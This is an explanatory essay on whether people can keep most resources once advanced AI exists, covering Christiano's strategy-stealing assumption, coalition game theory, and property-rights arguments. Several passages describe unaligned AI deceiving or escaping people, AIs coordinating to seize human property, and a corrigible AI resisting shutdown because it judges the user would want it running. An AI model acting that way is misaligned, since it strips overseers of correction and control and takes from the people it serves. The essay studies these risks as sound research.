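# Can people coordinate well enough to hold most resources after advanced AI?

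## What it would mean for people to hold most resources after advanced AI

Researchers who study the long-term effects of advanced AI use the term to mean AI that can do nearly all the work people now do. Resources here are anything that lets its holder shape the future, such as money, land, energy, computing power, weapons and access to space. In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), considered a case in which people hold 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems hold the other 1%. Unaligned systems have aims that no person gave them or would endorse. He asked whether people could then expect to end up with about 99% of all resources in the long run.

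Christiano tentatively answered yes, because a majority could copy whatever its rivals do. He called this claim the strategy-stealing assumption. If the answer is no, people could start with nearly all resources, have AI systems that serve them faithfully, and still lose most of what they had.

"About 99%" here is an expected value, an average over the ways things could go. It could mean a guaranteed 99% share, or a 99% chance of holding everything and a 1% chance of holding nothing. Most people would much prefer the guarantee, and a war or a winner-takes-all race would replace it with something closer to the gamble.

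### Aligned AI, flexible influence and coalitions

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI system as aligned with its operator when the system is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples for its operator, mistakenly believing the operator likes them when the operator prefers oranges, still counts as aligned. An aligned system can also overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because "what the operator wants" is hard to define, and he granted that a broader definition would be defensible.

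This definition ties alignment to an operator, who may be anyone. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. So most people could still have nothing in a world full of aligned AI.

Christiano gave a stock example of the opposite case in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. In it, a system's goal is for the long-run future to contain a great many paperclips, while humanity wants human flourishing. Even if the system is no cleverer than its rivals, it has the practical advantage of a settled goal, so it can start turning steel into paperclips today. People have not settled what they want from the distant future, so they need to keep their options open. Christiano calls what they need flexible influence, meaning resources or power whose holder can decide later what to use them for. Money and general-purpose chips are flexible, and a half-built cathedral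 is much less so. If staying flexible has drawbacks, such as slower growth or weaker defences, then people with 99% of the resources will get somewhat less than 99% of the future.

The people who hold the 99% in Christiano's case could be one coalition, a few hostile blocs, or billions of individuals who have agreed on nothing. A human coalition is a group of people, with the aligned AI systems working for them, who act together on at least some matters, and it can leave many people out.

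### What the 99% could be a share of

Wealth is the obvious but imperfect measure of resources. It uses prices to add up different kinds of resources, and the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of all wealth while the poorer half own 2%. But prices reflect what buyers will pay under present laws and technology. A missile's price is a poor guide to what its owner can extract by threatening to launch it, and a chip's price may be a poor guide to its worth once chips do most of the work.

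Computing power may come closer to what matters in that world, since it would be something like the labour force. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling may be significant but probably falls far short of the millions of chips that would close much of the gap. The estimates also compare chips by their peak speed, which real workloads do not always reach.

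Military power is distributed differently again, and the distribution depends on whether it is measured by spending or by nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, of which the United States accounted for 33%, China for 12% and Russia for 6.6% (*World Military Expenditure 2025*, 2026). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States together hold about 83% of the 9,745 usable nuclear warheads, while China's roughly 620 make up about 6%. Russia's nuclear stockpile is roughly similar in size to that of the United States, although Russia spends about a fifth as much on its military.

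Percentages are also a doubtful guide to what weapons can do. SIPRI estimates that North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads, about 0.6% of the world's usable total. Its neighbours have far more reason to fear it than that fraction suggests, because a handful of warheads can destroy several cities. A holder of 1% of the world's weapons may therefore have much more than 1% of the influence.

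The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so people who own 99% of the Earth would still own only a very small part of what an advanced civilisation might reach in space. Nobody owns the rest, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming it. Their 99% share would carry over to space only if each party gained access to space roughly in proportion to what it holds on Earth. If the first to arrive can keep others out, a lead of a few years may matter much more than the initial share of Earth.

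These differences matter because holders can only partly exchange one resource for another today. Nuclear states do not sell warheads, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. A party with 99% of the world's money but little of its force might be unable to buy force when it needs it. If holders could exchange resources freely, they could use money to buy computing power and computing power to design weapons or rockets, and a majority on one measure would soon become a majority on the rest.

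### Legal title and effective control

Holding something can mean having legal title to it, or having effective control, so that what happens to it depends on the holder's decisions. With AI chips, title and control can already belong to different parties. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally, without strict legal criteria, and counts rented computing power as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out. Outside investors have a joint stake in some data centres, and other data centres serve as collateral for loans.

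The companies that train the best-known AI systems barely appear in those figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both own very little of the hardware they use. Using chips also doesn't always mean controlling them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Governments can influence who gets chips without owning or renting any. For example, official Nvidia exports to China paused after the United States tightened its controls on one chip model, the H20.

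An owner, a tenant, a lender and a state may each control part of what one data centre does. With advanced AI, the systems that make the day-to-day decisions would also control part of it. AI systems have no legal title to anything today, so the unaligned AI's 1% in Christiano's case is most naturally read as a share of control. That share could grow without any change in ownership records. For example, a shareholder might keep every share in a company whose AI managers make decisions she can neither understand nor reverse.

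A reasonable test of whether an owner controls a resource is whether its use would change if she changed her mind. If it would not, her legal title gives her little influence over the future, however much she owns. The test is hard to apply from outside, because an owner who never objects looks the same whether or not an objection would work. No published statistic measures control in this sense, since the figures for wealth and chips measure title or use.

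### Which people hold the majority

Even where people have both title and control, "people hold the majority" describes very different worlds. Ownership could be broad, with billions of people each holding enough to matter. One state or bloc could hold nearly everything, leaving everyone else dependent on its goodwill. A handful of company founders, officials or heirs could also hold nearly everything, whether they acquired it lawfully or seized it. All of these outcomes score 99% in Christiano's case.

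That score reveals little about how resources are divided among people. For example, people own essentially all present-day wealth, directly or through companies and governments. Yet the World Inequality Lab finds that the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity, and that their share of the total has risen from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6%. Computing power is closer to being owned by one bloc, because its five largest owners are all subject to the same government, although investors in many countries hold their shares.

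How widely people own things also affects how easily they can act together. Five owners can settle a matter in one meeting, but eight billion face what economists call the free-rider problem, in which each gains from a common effort whether or not they contribute, so too few do. A group of people holding most resources would probably stay united most easily if it were small, but many who hope that people will hold most resources would not see that as the outcome they hoped for.

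### The premises, in order

For people to go from 99% at the start to about 99% at the end, five things have to be true.

1. **Aligned AI exists.** It must also be about as capable as unaligned AI, or the majority will be outthought. The dispute over whether people can keep their resources takes this premise as given.
2. **People start with most resources.** This fits a world in which alignment mostly works and the few unaligned systems come from accident or malice. If companies deploy unaligned systems widely before anyone notices the problem, AI could hold the majority from the outset.
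3. **People want to keep them.** Owners may prefer to spend what they have, or may hand it to an AI system that they wrongly trust. Those who care little about the distant future have little reason to compete for it.
4. **People can act together where they must.** They might need to shut down a dangerous system, or to stop an arms race that leaves every side poorer. How often they must is itself in dispute. If each group can protect its own share separately, the premise asks for very little.
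5. **A minority cannot overturn the result by growth or by force.** It could get ahead by saving more or by accepting risks that others refuse. It could also attack, or threaten to.

The premises are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can mislead. Someone who granted the first and gave each of the other four 90% would get 66% by treating them as independent. But a majority that acts together well can block a minority's attack, so the fourth premise supports the fifth, and a majority that never faces an attack has less need to act together. The second and fourth can conflict, because coordination is easiest when the starting distribution is narrow.

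### How unequal growth changes shares

Growth can overturn a majority without a shot or a theft, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose the larger holder starts with share $L$ and multiplies its holdings by $a$ every year, while the smaller starts with $S = 1 - L$ and multiplies its holdings by $b$. After $t$ years the smaller holder's share of the total is

$$\frac{S\,b^t}{S\,b^t + L\,a^t}$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the two are level when $(b/a)^t = L/S$, that is, after

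$$t = \frac{\ln(L/S)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

years. Take a start of 99% to 1%, with the smaller holder doubling each year and the larger growing by 50%. Then $L/S$ is 99, $b/a$ is 4/3, and the two are level after about 16 years. The smaller holder has about 15% after ten years and about 99% after 32, which reverses the starting position. At the crossing point the larger holder is roughly 650 times richer than when it began. It has lost its majority and, in absolute terms, nothing else, so how bad the outcome is depends on whether the holder cares about its share or about its standard of living.

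Ordinary spending can create the gap in growth even if neither party has better technology. If both parties can double their holdings each year but the larger one consumes half of its gains, it grows by only 50%, which reproduces the example exactly. This is why the third premise matters so much.

Only the ratio of the two growth factors matters, and OpenAI's computing power has recently grown relative to the world's in the same ratio of four to three. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In what it calls a naïve illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is faster than the formula above would give, because the total that Epoch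 assumes will triple includes the two companies' own computing power. If everyone else's computing power tripled instead, the pair would have about 51% after five years.

When growth rates differ by less, the shift takes far longer. The World Inequality Lab finds that the largest fortunes have grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice the rate for the poorer half of the world. At 8% against 4%, a holder starting with 1% of the total would need about 120 years to reach half. In that time, taxes, wars, inheritance or a change of law could intervene. A gap as large as the one in the 16-year example would leave much less time to react.

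The formula assumes that the gap persists, that neither side takes anything from the other, and that there is always more to acquire. The last assumption eventually fails on a finite planet. If both holders in the 16-year example ran out of new resources to acquire after ten years, the smaller holder's share would stop at about 15%, and could rise further only through trade or force.

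## The view that a majority can keep its share by copying its rivals

The case for expecting people to keep about 99% of resources starts from a theorem by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. Her *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* shows that in a contest for a fixed total, a large majority can secure roughly its proportional share by copying its rivals, even if it knows little about which plans will work. Christiano later applied this result to people and unaligned AI. How well it applies depends on how closely the real contest resembles Taylor's model.

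### Taylor's model

In the model, $n$ players divide a fixed total. Each player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ from the same list. Player $i$ then receives a share $s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, which depends on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, $x$, that the players may not know. No share is negative and the shares always add to one, so Taylor calls this a unit-sum game.

The game is symmetric if players who exchange actions also exchange shares. Formally, for every reordering $p$ of the players,

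$$s_{p(i)}(x,a_1,\dots,a_n) = s_i(x,a_{p(1)},\dots,a_{p(n)})$$

On the right-hand side player $i$ does what player $p(i)$ did on the left, and so gets what player $p(i)$ got. (Taylor's own formula attaches $p$ to the other share. With three or more players, that version would force everyone to receive an equal share whatever they did, so it must be a slip.)

A coalition is a set of players who choose together, and every player belongs to exactly one. Its policy is a probability distribution over the combined actions of its members. For example, a coalition might toss a coin to decide whether to send all its members north or all of them south. Different coalitions randomize independently. Taylor adds up the expected shares of a coalition's members and looks for policies that make this sum large for every possible $x$.

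In Christiano's case, each player can represent an equal share of the world's resources. With 100 players, an unaligned AI that holds 1% is one player, and people are the other 99.

### Why copying secures a proportional share

Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where $k$ is any whole number above one. If the coalition knows the other coalitions' policies, it can get at least $(k-1)/k$ of the shares in expectation, whatever $x$ is. With $k = 100$, people who make up 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares.

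1. Treat everyone outside the majority as a single rival group. It has at most $n/k$ players.
2. Split the majority into $k-1$ groups, each the same size as the rival. The majority has enough players for this, because the groups need at most $(k-1)n/k$ between them. Any players left over take some arbitrary action.
3. Let each group draw its actions from the rival's policy, using its own dice. There are now $k$ groups, including the rival, that behave in statistically identical ways. Since the game is symmetric, all $k$ expect the same share.
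4. These $k$ equal shares cannot add up to more than one, so each is at most $1/k$. The rival gets at most $1/k$, and the majority gets everything else.

The argument works for each value of $x$ separately, so the majority does not need accurate beliefs about the world. Suppose $x$ determines whether the north or the south is rich, and the rival has gone north because it is better informed. The copying groups go north too, and so benefit from the rival's information without having it themselves. Taylor thought this was good news if most powerful AI systems turn out to share human values, since those systems could then secure a large fraction of the universe without having to guess correctly what it is like.

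Minorities have no such guarantee of keeping their share. Taylor's Theorem 1 rests on a game in which every player names a number and those who named the most popular number split the total. Suppose 51 of 100 players form a coalition and the numbers run from 1 to 100. The coalition secretly picks a number at random and all 51 name it. Each outsider has a one in a hundred chance of guessing the number, and even then would share the total with at least 51 others. Together, the 49 outsiders can expect less than 1% of the total.

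### How much coordination copying requires

The copying plan requires the members of each group to coordinate as well as the rival's members do. The groups do not have to communicate or trust one another, and they can otherwise be enemies. If the rival is a single player, each group is too, and the plan requires no coordination.

The copying plan needs no secret shared beyond one group. Taylor thought this mattered because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. A plan that relies on a secret known to the whole majority is therefore fragile. In the number-naming game, one leak would let all 49 outsiders name the winning number and take 49% of the total.

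Coordination within a group could still be hard, because a "player" in the model is a unit of resources, and one person may hold far less than a unit. If eight billion people held their 99% in equal parts, a group would need about 80 million of them to match an AI that holds 1% and acts as a single agent. The groups would be much smaller under the present distribution of wealth, since fewer than 10,000 of the richest people hold 1% of all wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab. So the theorem applies more easily to a world with a few large owners than to one with broad ownership.

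The plan also requires the majority to know its rival's policy, which the rival could try to hide. Standard game theory provides a solution if the players know $x$ or share the same beliefs about it. In 1951 John Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players follow the same policy and nobody can gain by deviating alone. Suppose the $k$ equal-sized groups are the players, and $k-1$ of them follow this equilibrium policy. Whatever the rival does, it then expects at most its equilibrium share, which is no more than $1/k$. A majority that understands the world well enough can therefore protect its share without knowing its rival's policy. It must be capable enough to find the equilibrium, which is one reason the case depends on aligned AI being about as capable as unaligned AI.

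A majority that coordinates more may do better than its proportional share. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which everyone else joins forces against one player. It compares the symmetric Nash equilibrium with the best results a coalition can get with partial and with full communication. These three values can differ, and copying secures something close to the lowest.

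Taylor herself pointed out a harder problem, which is that her players all choose from the same list of actions, while in reality the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. A mining company may gain by digging under its own land, but someone who copies it by digging under a car park gains nothing. Taylor suggested treating each action as a method for turning an agent's own situation into a plan for gathering resources. She did not know how to extract such a method from one agent's behaviour so that another could use it, and left the problem open.

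### A majority that gets less than its proportion

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found that a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game. He had at first suspected that Theorem 2 established very little. Subtracting $1/n$ from every share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, so the theorem seemed to mean only that a majority can always avoid losing a symmetric game of this kind.

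His example, in a version that another reader simplified, has five players who each choose red or blue. Players who chose the less common colour win. Each of the others pays 1, and the winners split the money equally. Two players form a pair and choose one red and one blue. The remaining three can see this before they choose, and they have only two kinds of reply. (Swapping the colours changes nothing.)

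| The trio's choice | All five players | The pair's total | The trio's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blue | 4 blue, 1 red | −1 + 4 = +3 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| Two blue, one red | 3 blue, 2 red | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 | −1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5 |

The pair wins at least 0.5 whatever the trio does. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns this back into a unit-sum game, in which the losers get nothing and the winners divide the whole total. The trio can therefore secure at most half of the total, although it makes up 60% of the players.

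This agrees with Theorem 2, which guarantees a coalition of 60% only one half, because 60% is more than one half but less than two thirds. In a comment on Taylor's post, Armstrong concluded that nobody can improve on her guarantee in general. With more colours, he could construct games in which coalitions of almost two thirds of the players still get only half.

The trio loses because it contains one complete copy of the pair plus one spare player, who loses whichever colour they pick. A majority's guaranteed share therefore depends on how many complete copies of its rival it contains. With $q$ complete copies, the guarantee is $q/(q+1)$. Because only complete copies count, the guarantee can fall short of a narrow majority's starting share by up to a sixth of the total, but for a large majority the gap is almost zero. A coalition with slightly less than 99% contains 98 complete copies of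 its rival, so its guarantee is 98/99, or about 98.99%. Armstrong's game is therefore a serious warning for people who hold 60% of resources, but it is almost irrelevant at 99%.

The colour game also shows that Taylor's guarantee applies to a coalition's total, not to each member. In the trio's best reply, two members do exactly as well as the rival pair, and the third gets nothing. Those two could make a separate agreement and leave the third to bear the whole loss. In this way, people as a whole could keep 99% while many individuals lost everything.

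### Christiano's argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) set out what must be true for Taylor's result to apply to people and AI. Whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources must be able to do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. If they can, people with 99% of resources can divide into 99 groups, each of which does as well as the AI.

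The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument about board games in which players alternate turns, both have the same moves available, and an extra move never does any harm. If the second player had a strategy that was certain to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument works without anyone knowing what the strategy would be, and it doesn't help either player find a good one.

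Christiano likewise assumed that an equally good strategy exists. He expected an aligned AI to find it by using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its own strategy, rather than by watching the unaligned AI and imitating its moves, which would often be too late. This partly answers Taylor's worry about different starting points, because an AI that runs the same kind of search from its own position will get a plan that suits that position.

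One of his reasons for treating the assumption as a default is that he thinks present decisions, extinction aside, barely change what civilisation could eventually achieve, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Reaching them sooner would bring in more resources, but present decisions change the date by decades, which is little compared with the billions of years that astronomical events take. If he is right, the contest is close to Taylor's, in which the total is fixed, and what people do now mainly affects how much weight different preferences will carry.

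Control of resources is one of the main sources of influence today, and most ways of gathering resources seem easy to copy. An aligned AI could run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Some strategies depend on working with allies who share the same values. A majority can copy these strategies from a minority because it has at least as many potential allies, but a minority cannot copy them from a majority.

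Christiano was less sure about politics. A parliament with obscure rules might allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values and that nobody else can copy. People could set up a different parliament, but only by acting together, and he was unsure whether that would work. His argument also relied on agents with different preferences tending to reach efficient outcomes over time. He expected this because otherwise they could make changes they would all prefer, but he admitted that it is not obvious, because bargaining can fail.

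He then listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

1. people can build capable AI but not aligned AI;
2. human values drift from one generation to the next;
3. institutions pursue aims of their own;
4. people need to stay alive, and machines do not need the same conditions;
5. an opponent can manipulate the people whose wishes an aligned AI follows;
6. some values are easier than others to persuade people of;
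7. bargaining rewards agents with certain values, such as those willing to make threats;
8. reckless agents can use risky strategies that others refuse;
9. agents with simple, explicit values may find it easier to unite;
10. influence over simulated civilisations may matter in ways that are hard to predict;
11. people want many things besides long-run influence.

He considered the failure of alignment the most important of these and thought several others were probably minor. He concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that researchers can act as if it were, then study how it could fail. The approximation also let alignment researchers aim for something more modest. If people can compete for flexible influence on equal terms, they can decide later what to do with it, so nobody has to specify human values completely in advance.

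Some readers accepted nearly all of the list and drew the opposite conclusion. The post persuaded one of them that the assumption is mostly false, since so many of the failures favour the unaligned side. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because nearly all the failures on the list are ways the real contest differs from Taylor's game. The two sides disagree about how large those differences are. For example, if an advantage let an unaligned AI gain ten times as much as an equally rich group of people, its 1% share would grow to about 9%, and Christiano could still call the assumption a reasonable approximation. If the advantage let the AI kill everyone, people would have no share left, and the assumption would not be even approximately true.

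### Can a deferential AI copy a subtle strategy?

The most detailed criticism came from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and AI. It concerns corrigible AI, which lets its user stay in control and correct it or shut it down. Christiano had described such systems as serving a user's short-term preferences, whereas an unaligned AI could plan for the distant future with superhuman skill. Dai argued that a system that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand complicated strategies. Such a system cannot copy a rival's strategy that its user does not understand.

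Dai compared the problem to a game of chess against a superhuman opponent. A weak player may see that the opponent is taking up better positions, but knowing this is of little use unless the player lets a program that tries directly to win choose every move. The player then no longer decides how to play. People could face the same problem in real competition if they do not recognise the worth of the most valuable resources, such as a reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop.

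Christiano answered that he meant something broader by short-term preferences, including requests such as "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company", or a request for flexible influence. He did not mean an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected that Christiano was switching between two meanings, a narrow one that made the AI sound safe and a broad one that made it sound competitive.

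Christiano replied that he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what users would want if they understood the situation better. He considered this reading unavoidable because a user who faces a much more capable system may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, so their wish to stay in control can only refer to what they would conclude with more understanding. The narrower systems in his earlier writing, he said, were steps in a training process. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even more capable AI, whose judgements about which resources are valuable would take into account everything that unaligned systems know.

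A commenter, riceissa, then listed six things that "short-term" could mean. Christiano accepted two: the preferences concern the near future, and the AI judges its next action instead of pursuing an open-ended goal. Neither requires the user to understand the strategy. Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, worried that an AI serving preferences about the near future would conclude that people want to eat junk food. Christiano replied that people rank near-term events partly by what those events lead to later, so the AI would take long-term consequences into account.

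This makes it easier to see how a corrigible AI could compete, but it also makes the AI less obviously corrigible. Dai pointed out that such a system might resist a user's attempt to switch it off if it judged that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Earlier researchers had introduced corrigibility largely to rule that out. Christiano replied that developers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway as a safeguard, and agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing.

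The reply seems to work only if the AI predicts people's considered wishes well. A system can be aligned by Christiano's definition and still get them wrong, just as the shopping AI could buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. Even if the AI predicts them correctly, its user may have no way to check. She would then fail the test of effective control, because changing her mind might not change what the AI does with her resources.

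Dai once proposed a more modest instruction, to find a strategy useful for a wide range of long-term goals. Christiano accepted this as the minimum to expect, even from an AI that understood nothing about its user. The instruction could plausibly work for accumulating money or computing power, which serve almost any goal. It helps less when the user has to choose between more influence and something else they care about, such as safety or a way of life.

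### Later attempts to make the assumption precise

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a property of a single AI system or training method. He asked whether the system is equally good at pursuing all the goals that people might give it. To compare very different goals, he measured how high the system's actions ranked among the possible actions for each goal.

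Suppose someone ranks all possible actions by how well they serve a goal $U$ and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. Let $q^*$ be the smallest fraction for which this random choice does at least as well as the AI system $M$. Hubinger defines the system's optimisation power, in bits, as

$$\mathrm{opt}_U(M) = -\log_2 q^*$$

A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/32 of actions has 5 bits of optimisation power, and one that matches a random pick from the best millionth has about 20. Hubinger gives simple plans more weight than complicated ones, so goals that require complicated plans need more optimisation power. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces have nearly the same number of bits, meaning a small standard deviation, across the goals that people might want to pursue.

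Hubinger's example is an AI system that faithfully serves Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, his family to be safe, and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, Pichai may give it a great deal of power for profit without noticing that his other aims will suffer. Competition from companies with similar systems could even force him to do so. Hubinger considered this a realistic concern because training methods at the time worked best for goals that are easy to measure.

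This failure can happen without an unaligned rival. Pichai's AI does what he tells it to do, and his share of the world's resources may even grow, but more and more of that share serves only the measurable part of what he wants. This would count as a success for people under Christiano's assumption, which is about how people do relative to AI systems with other aims, whereas Hubinger's condition is about how the different aims of the same people do relative to each other.

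*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written under Hubinger's supervision, compares these meanings. The board-game argument needs two players who take turns and have the same moves, and hardly any scenario in AI safety looks like that. The post also finds little support for Christiano's version in Taylor's theorems, because Theorem 1 covers one very special game and Theorem 2 requires a coalition of a certain size that knows its rivals' strategies. An unaligned AI might also be able to take actions that people cannot, or might deceive them about its plans. The post concludes that it is practically impossible to make the assumption true, because that would require solving most of the alignment problem.

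That conclusion has less force for people who already assume aligned and equally capable AI, as Christiano's 99% case does. The objection then rests on the asymmetries that alignment does not remove, such as people's need to stay alive. The post also acknowledges that the idea can be useful where success depends on one general resource. In the strategy video game StarCraft, for example, the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run, although the two sides may have quite different units. Money and computing power might play the same role in the real contest.

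### Copying a minority and stopping it

Even people who copy their rivals perfectly can keep their share and still lose resources. In Taylor's game the total is fixed, so whoever keeps their share also keeps what they had. But suppose one of 100 equal holders burns half of its resources in a race for territory, and the other 99 copy it to compete for the same territory. Each holder still has 1%, but of a total that may be much smaller. To avoid this, they would have to agree not to race, or prevent the first one from starting.

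Christiano thought that people had options besides copying. He wrote that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", and that either technical solutions or some kind of coordination might deal with the failures on his list. For example, if a reckless group is about to run an experiment that could destroy the world, no cautious person wants to copy it, but police or an army could shut down the laboratory.

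Stopping a minority takes much more coordination than copying it, because the 99 groups can no longer act separately. They have to notice the danger, agree that it is real, and decide who will act and who will provide the resources. Suppose that an intervention uses 1% of the world's resources and prevents a loss of 10%, spread evenly over the 99 groups. Together they save ten times what they use. But a group that acted alone would provide the full 1% to save itself about 0.1%, so each prefers to wait for the others. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), researchers at the AI company DeepMind, make the related point that when many players compete for a fixed total, forming an alliance can itself be a social dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and the alliance never forms.

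Copying a rival also works without everyone's agreement, while stopping one often doesn't. If ten of the 99 groups decline to copy the AI, each of the other 89 can still match it. But a ban on a weapon may fail to protect anyone if ten groups decline to join, because the AI may be able to buy the weapon from them.

Taylor's number-naming game gives a rough idea of what a fully united majority could do. The 51 players in the majority take almost everything because they all act on one choice and none of them leaks it. But the other 49 players could just as well be people as unaligned AI systems, and a majority united enough to shut out any dangerous minority could also dispossess a harmless one.

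## The view that property and law will keep people in possession

Stopping a dangerous minority takes collective action, but people already pay for much of it. Taxes fund the police, courts and armies that protect owners, whether or not each taxpayer cares about the result. Some economists and writers on AI therefore expect people to keep their resources without any new collective effort. People own nearly all the world's capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings and chips. If AI does the work, capital earns more, and its owners can live on the income.

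Owners of capital could gain a lot. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of national income in rich countries. They expect that share to approach 100% once machines can replace workers everywhere. At 100%, owners' income would be two and a half to five times what it is now even if total output stayed the same, and output would probably grow too.

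The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people could live on retirement income from what they own if all parties accept the same law, as Mohseni (2026) recounts in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Hanson thought shared law mattered more than shared values. Retired people are already in a similar position. Most no longer work and few could defend their savings by force, yet younger people mostly leave those savings alone.

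Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, applies similar reasoning to AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to deceive people or escape from them, so people have to watch it ever more closely. He thinks legal freedoms would weaken that reason. If he and Hanson are right, people could keep their property even among powerful AI systems that do not care about them, which is a much bolder claim than Christiano's.

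### Why AI systems might defend property they could seize

*The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) argues that an AI might respect property out of self-interest. If a group of AI systems took everything people own, every AI would see that ownership no longer protects the weak and that it might be next. Even an AI that nobody robbed would lose, because others would stop working and investing and there would be less to buy. So each AI does better if all of them leave people's property alone.

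Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement, like driving on the right, that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. A focal point can last without the parties liking each other or being equally strong, so Assadi thinks secure property could protect people even after their labour is worthless and they live entirely on what they own.

Assadi's main example is Alaska. He estimates its wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because seizing it would destroy trust in property. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and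 abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

Neither example quite fits people and AI. The Bolsheviks threatened nearly everyone's property, whereas AI systems that robbed people might not threaten anyone else's. Alaskans are fellow citizens with relatives and business partners in the other states, so it is hard to tell how much fear of setting a precedent protects them.

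Assadi accepts that the argument fails if AI systems would gain more than they lost by moving to a different arrangement. A single AI that needed nobody could take people's property without frightening anyone it depended on. Such an AI could emerge if AI systems improved their own software so quickly that one of them got far ahead of everyone else, which Assadi gives a 5–10% chance. AI systems that coordinated perfectly would not need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. He expects instead that many kinds of AI will spend years working with people under human law, and will still depend on that law when they no longer need human workers.

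### Could AI systems protect only one another's property?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI systems could rob people without alarming one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hen's eggs. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the big decisions. They argue that the human residents would end up with nearly all the real power, and that we can predict this without knowing how the residents would get around the laws.

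One technical objection to this view is that AI systems might be able to rob people without losing one another's trust. They may be able to inspect one another's minds, so they would not have to guess from an AI's treatment of people whether it would also rob other AIs. Two AI systems could also supervise the building of a third that both trust. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

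American history gives the objection some support. The United States removed the Cherokees and other peoples from their lands in the 1830s, and Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other Indian nations then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars with them grew worse. But settlers went on trusting the deeds to one another's farms, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Assadi concedes that the colonists of Tasmania may have gained by taking everything, but notes that most conquerors took less. Some royal houses in India, for example, kept their lands under British rule until 1948. He guesses that a society is most likely to have its property taken when it suddenly meets a separate and far stronger one.

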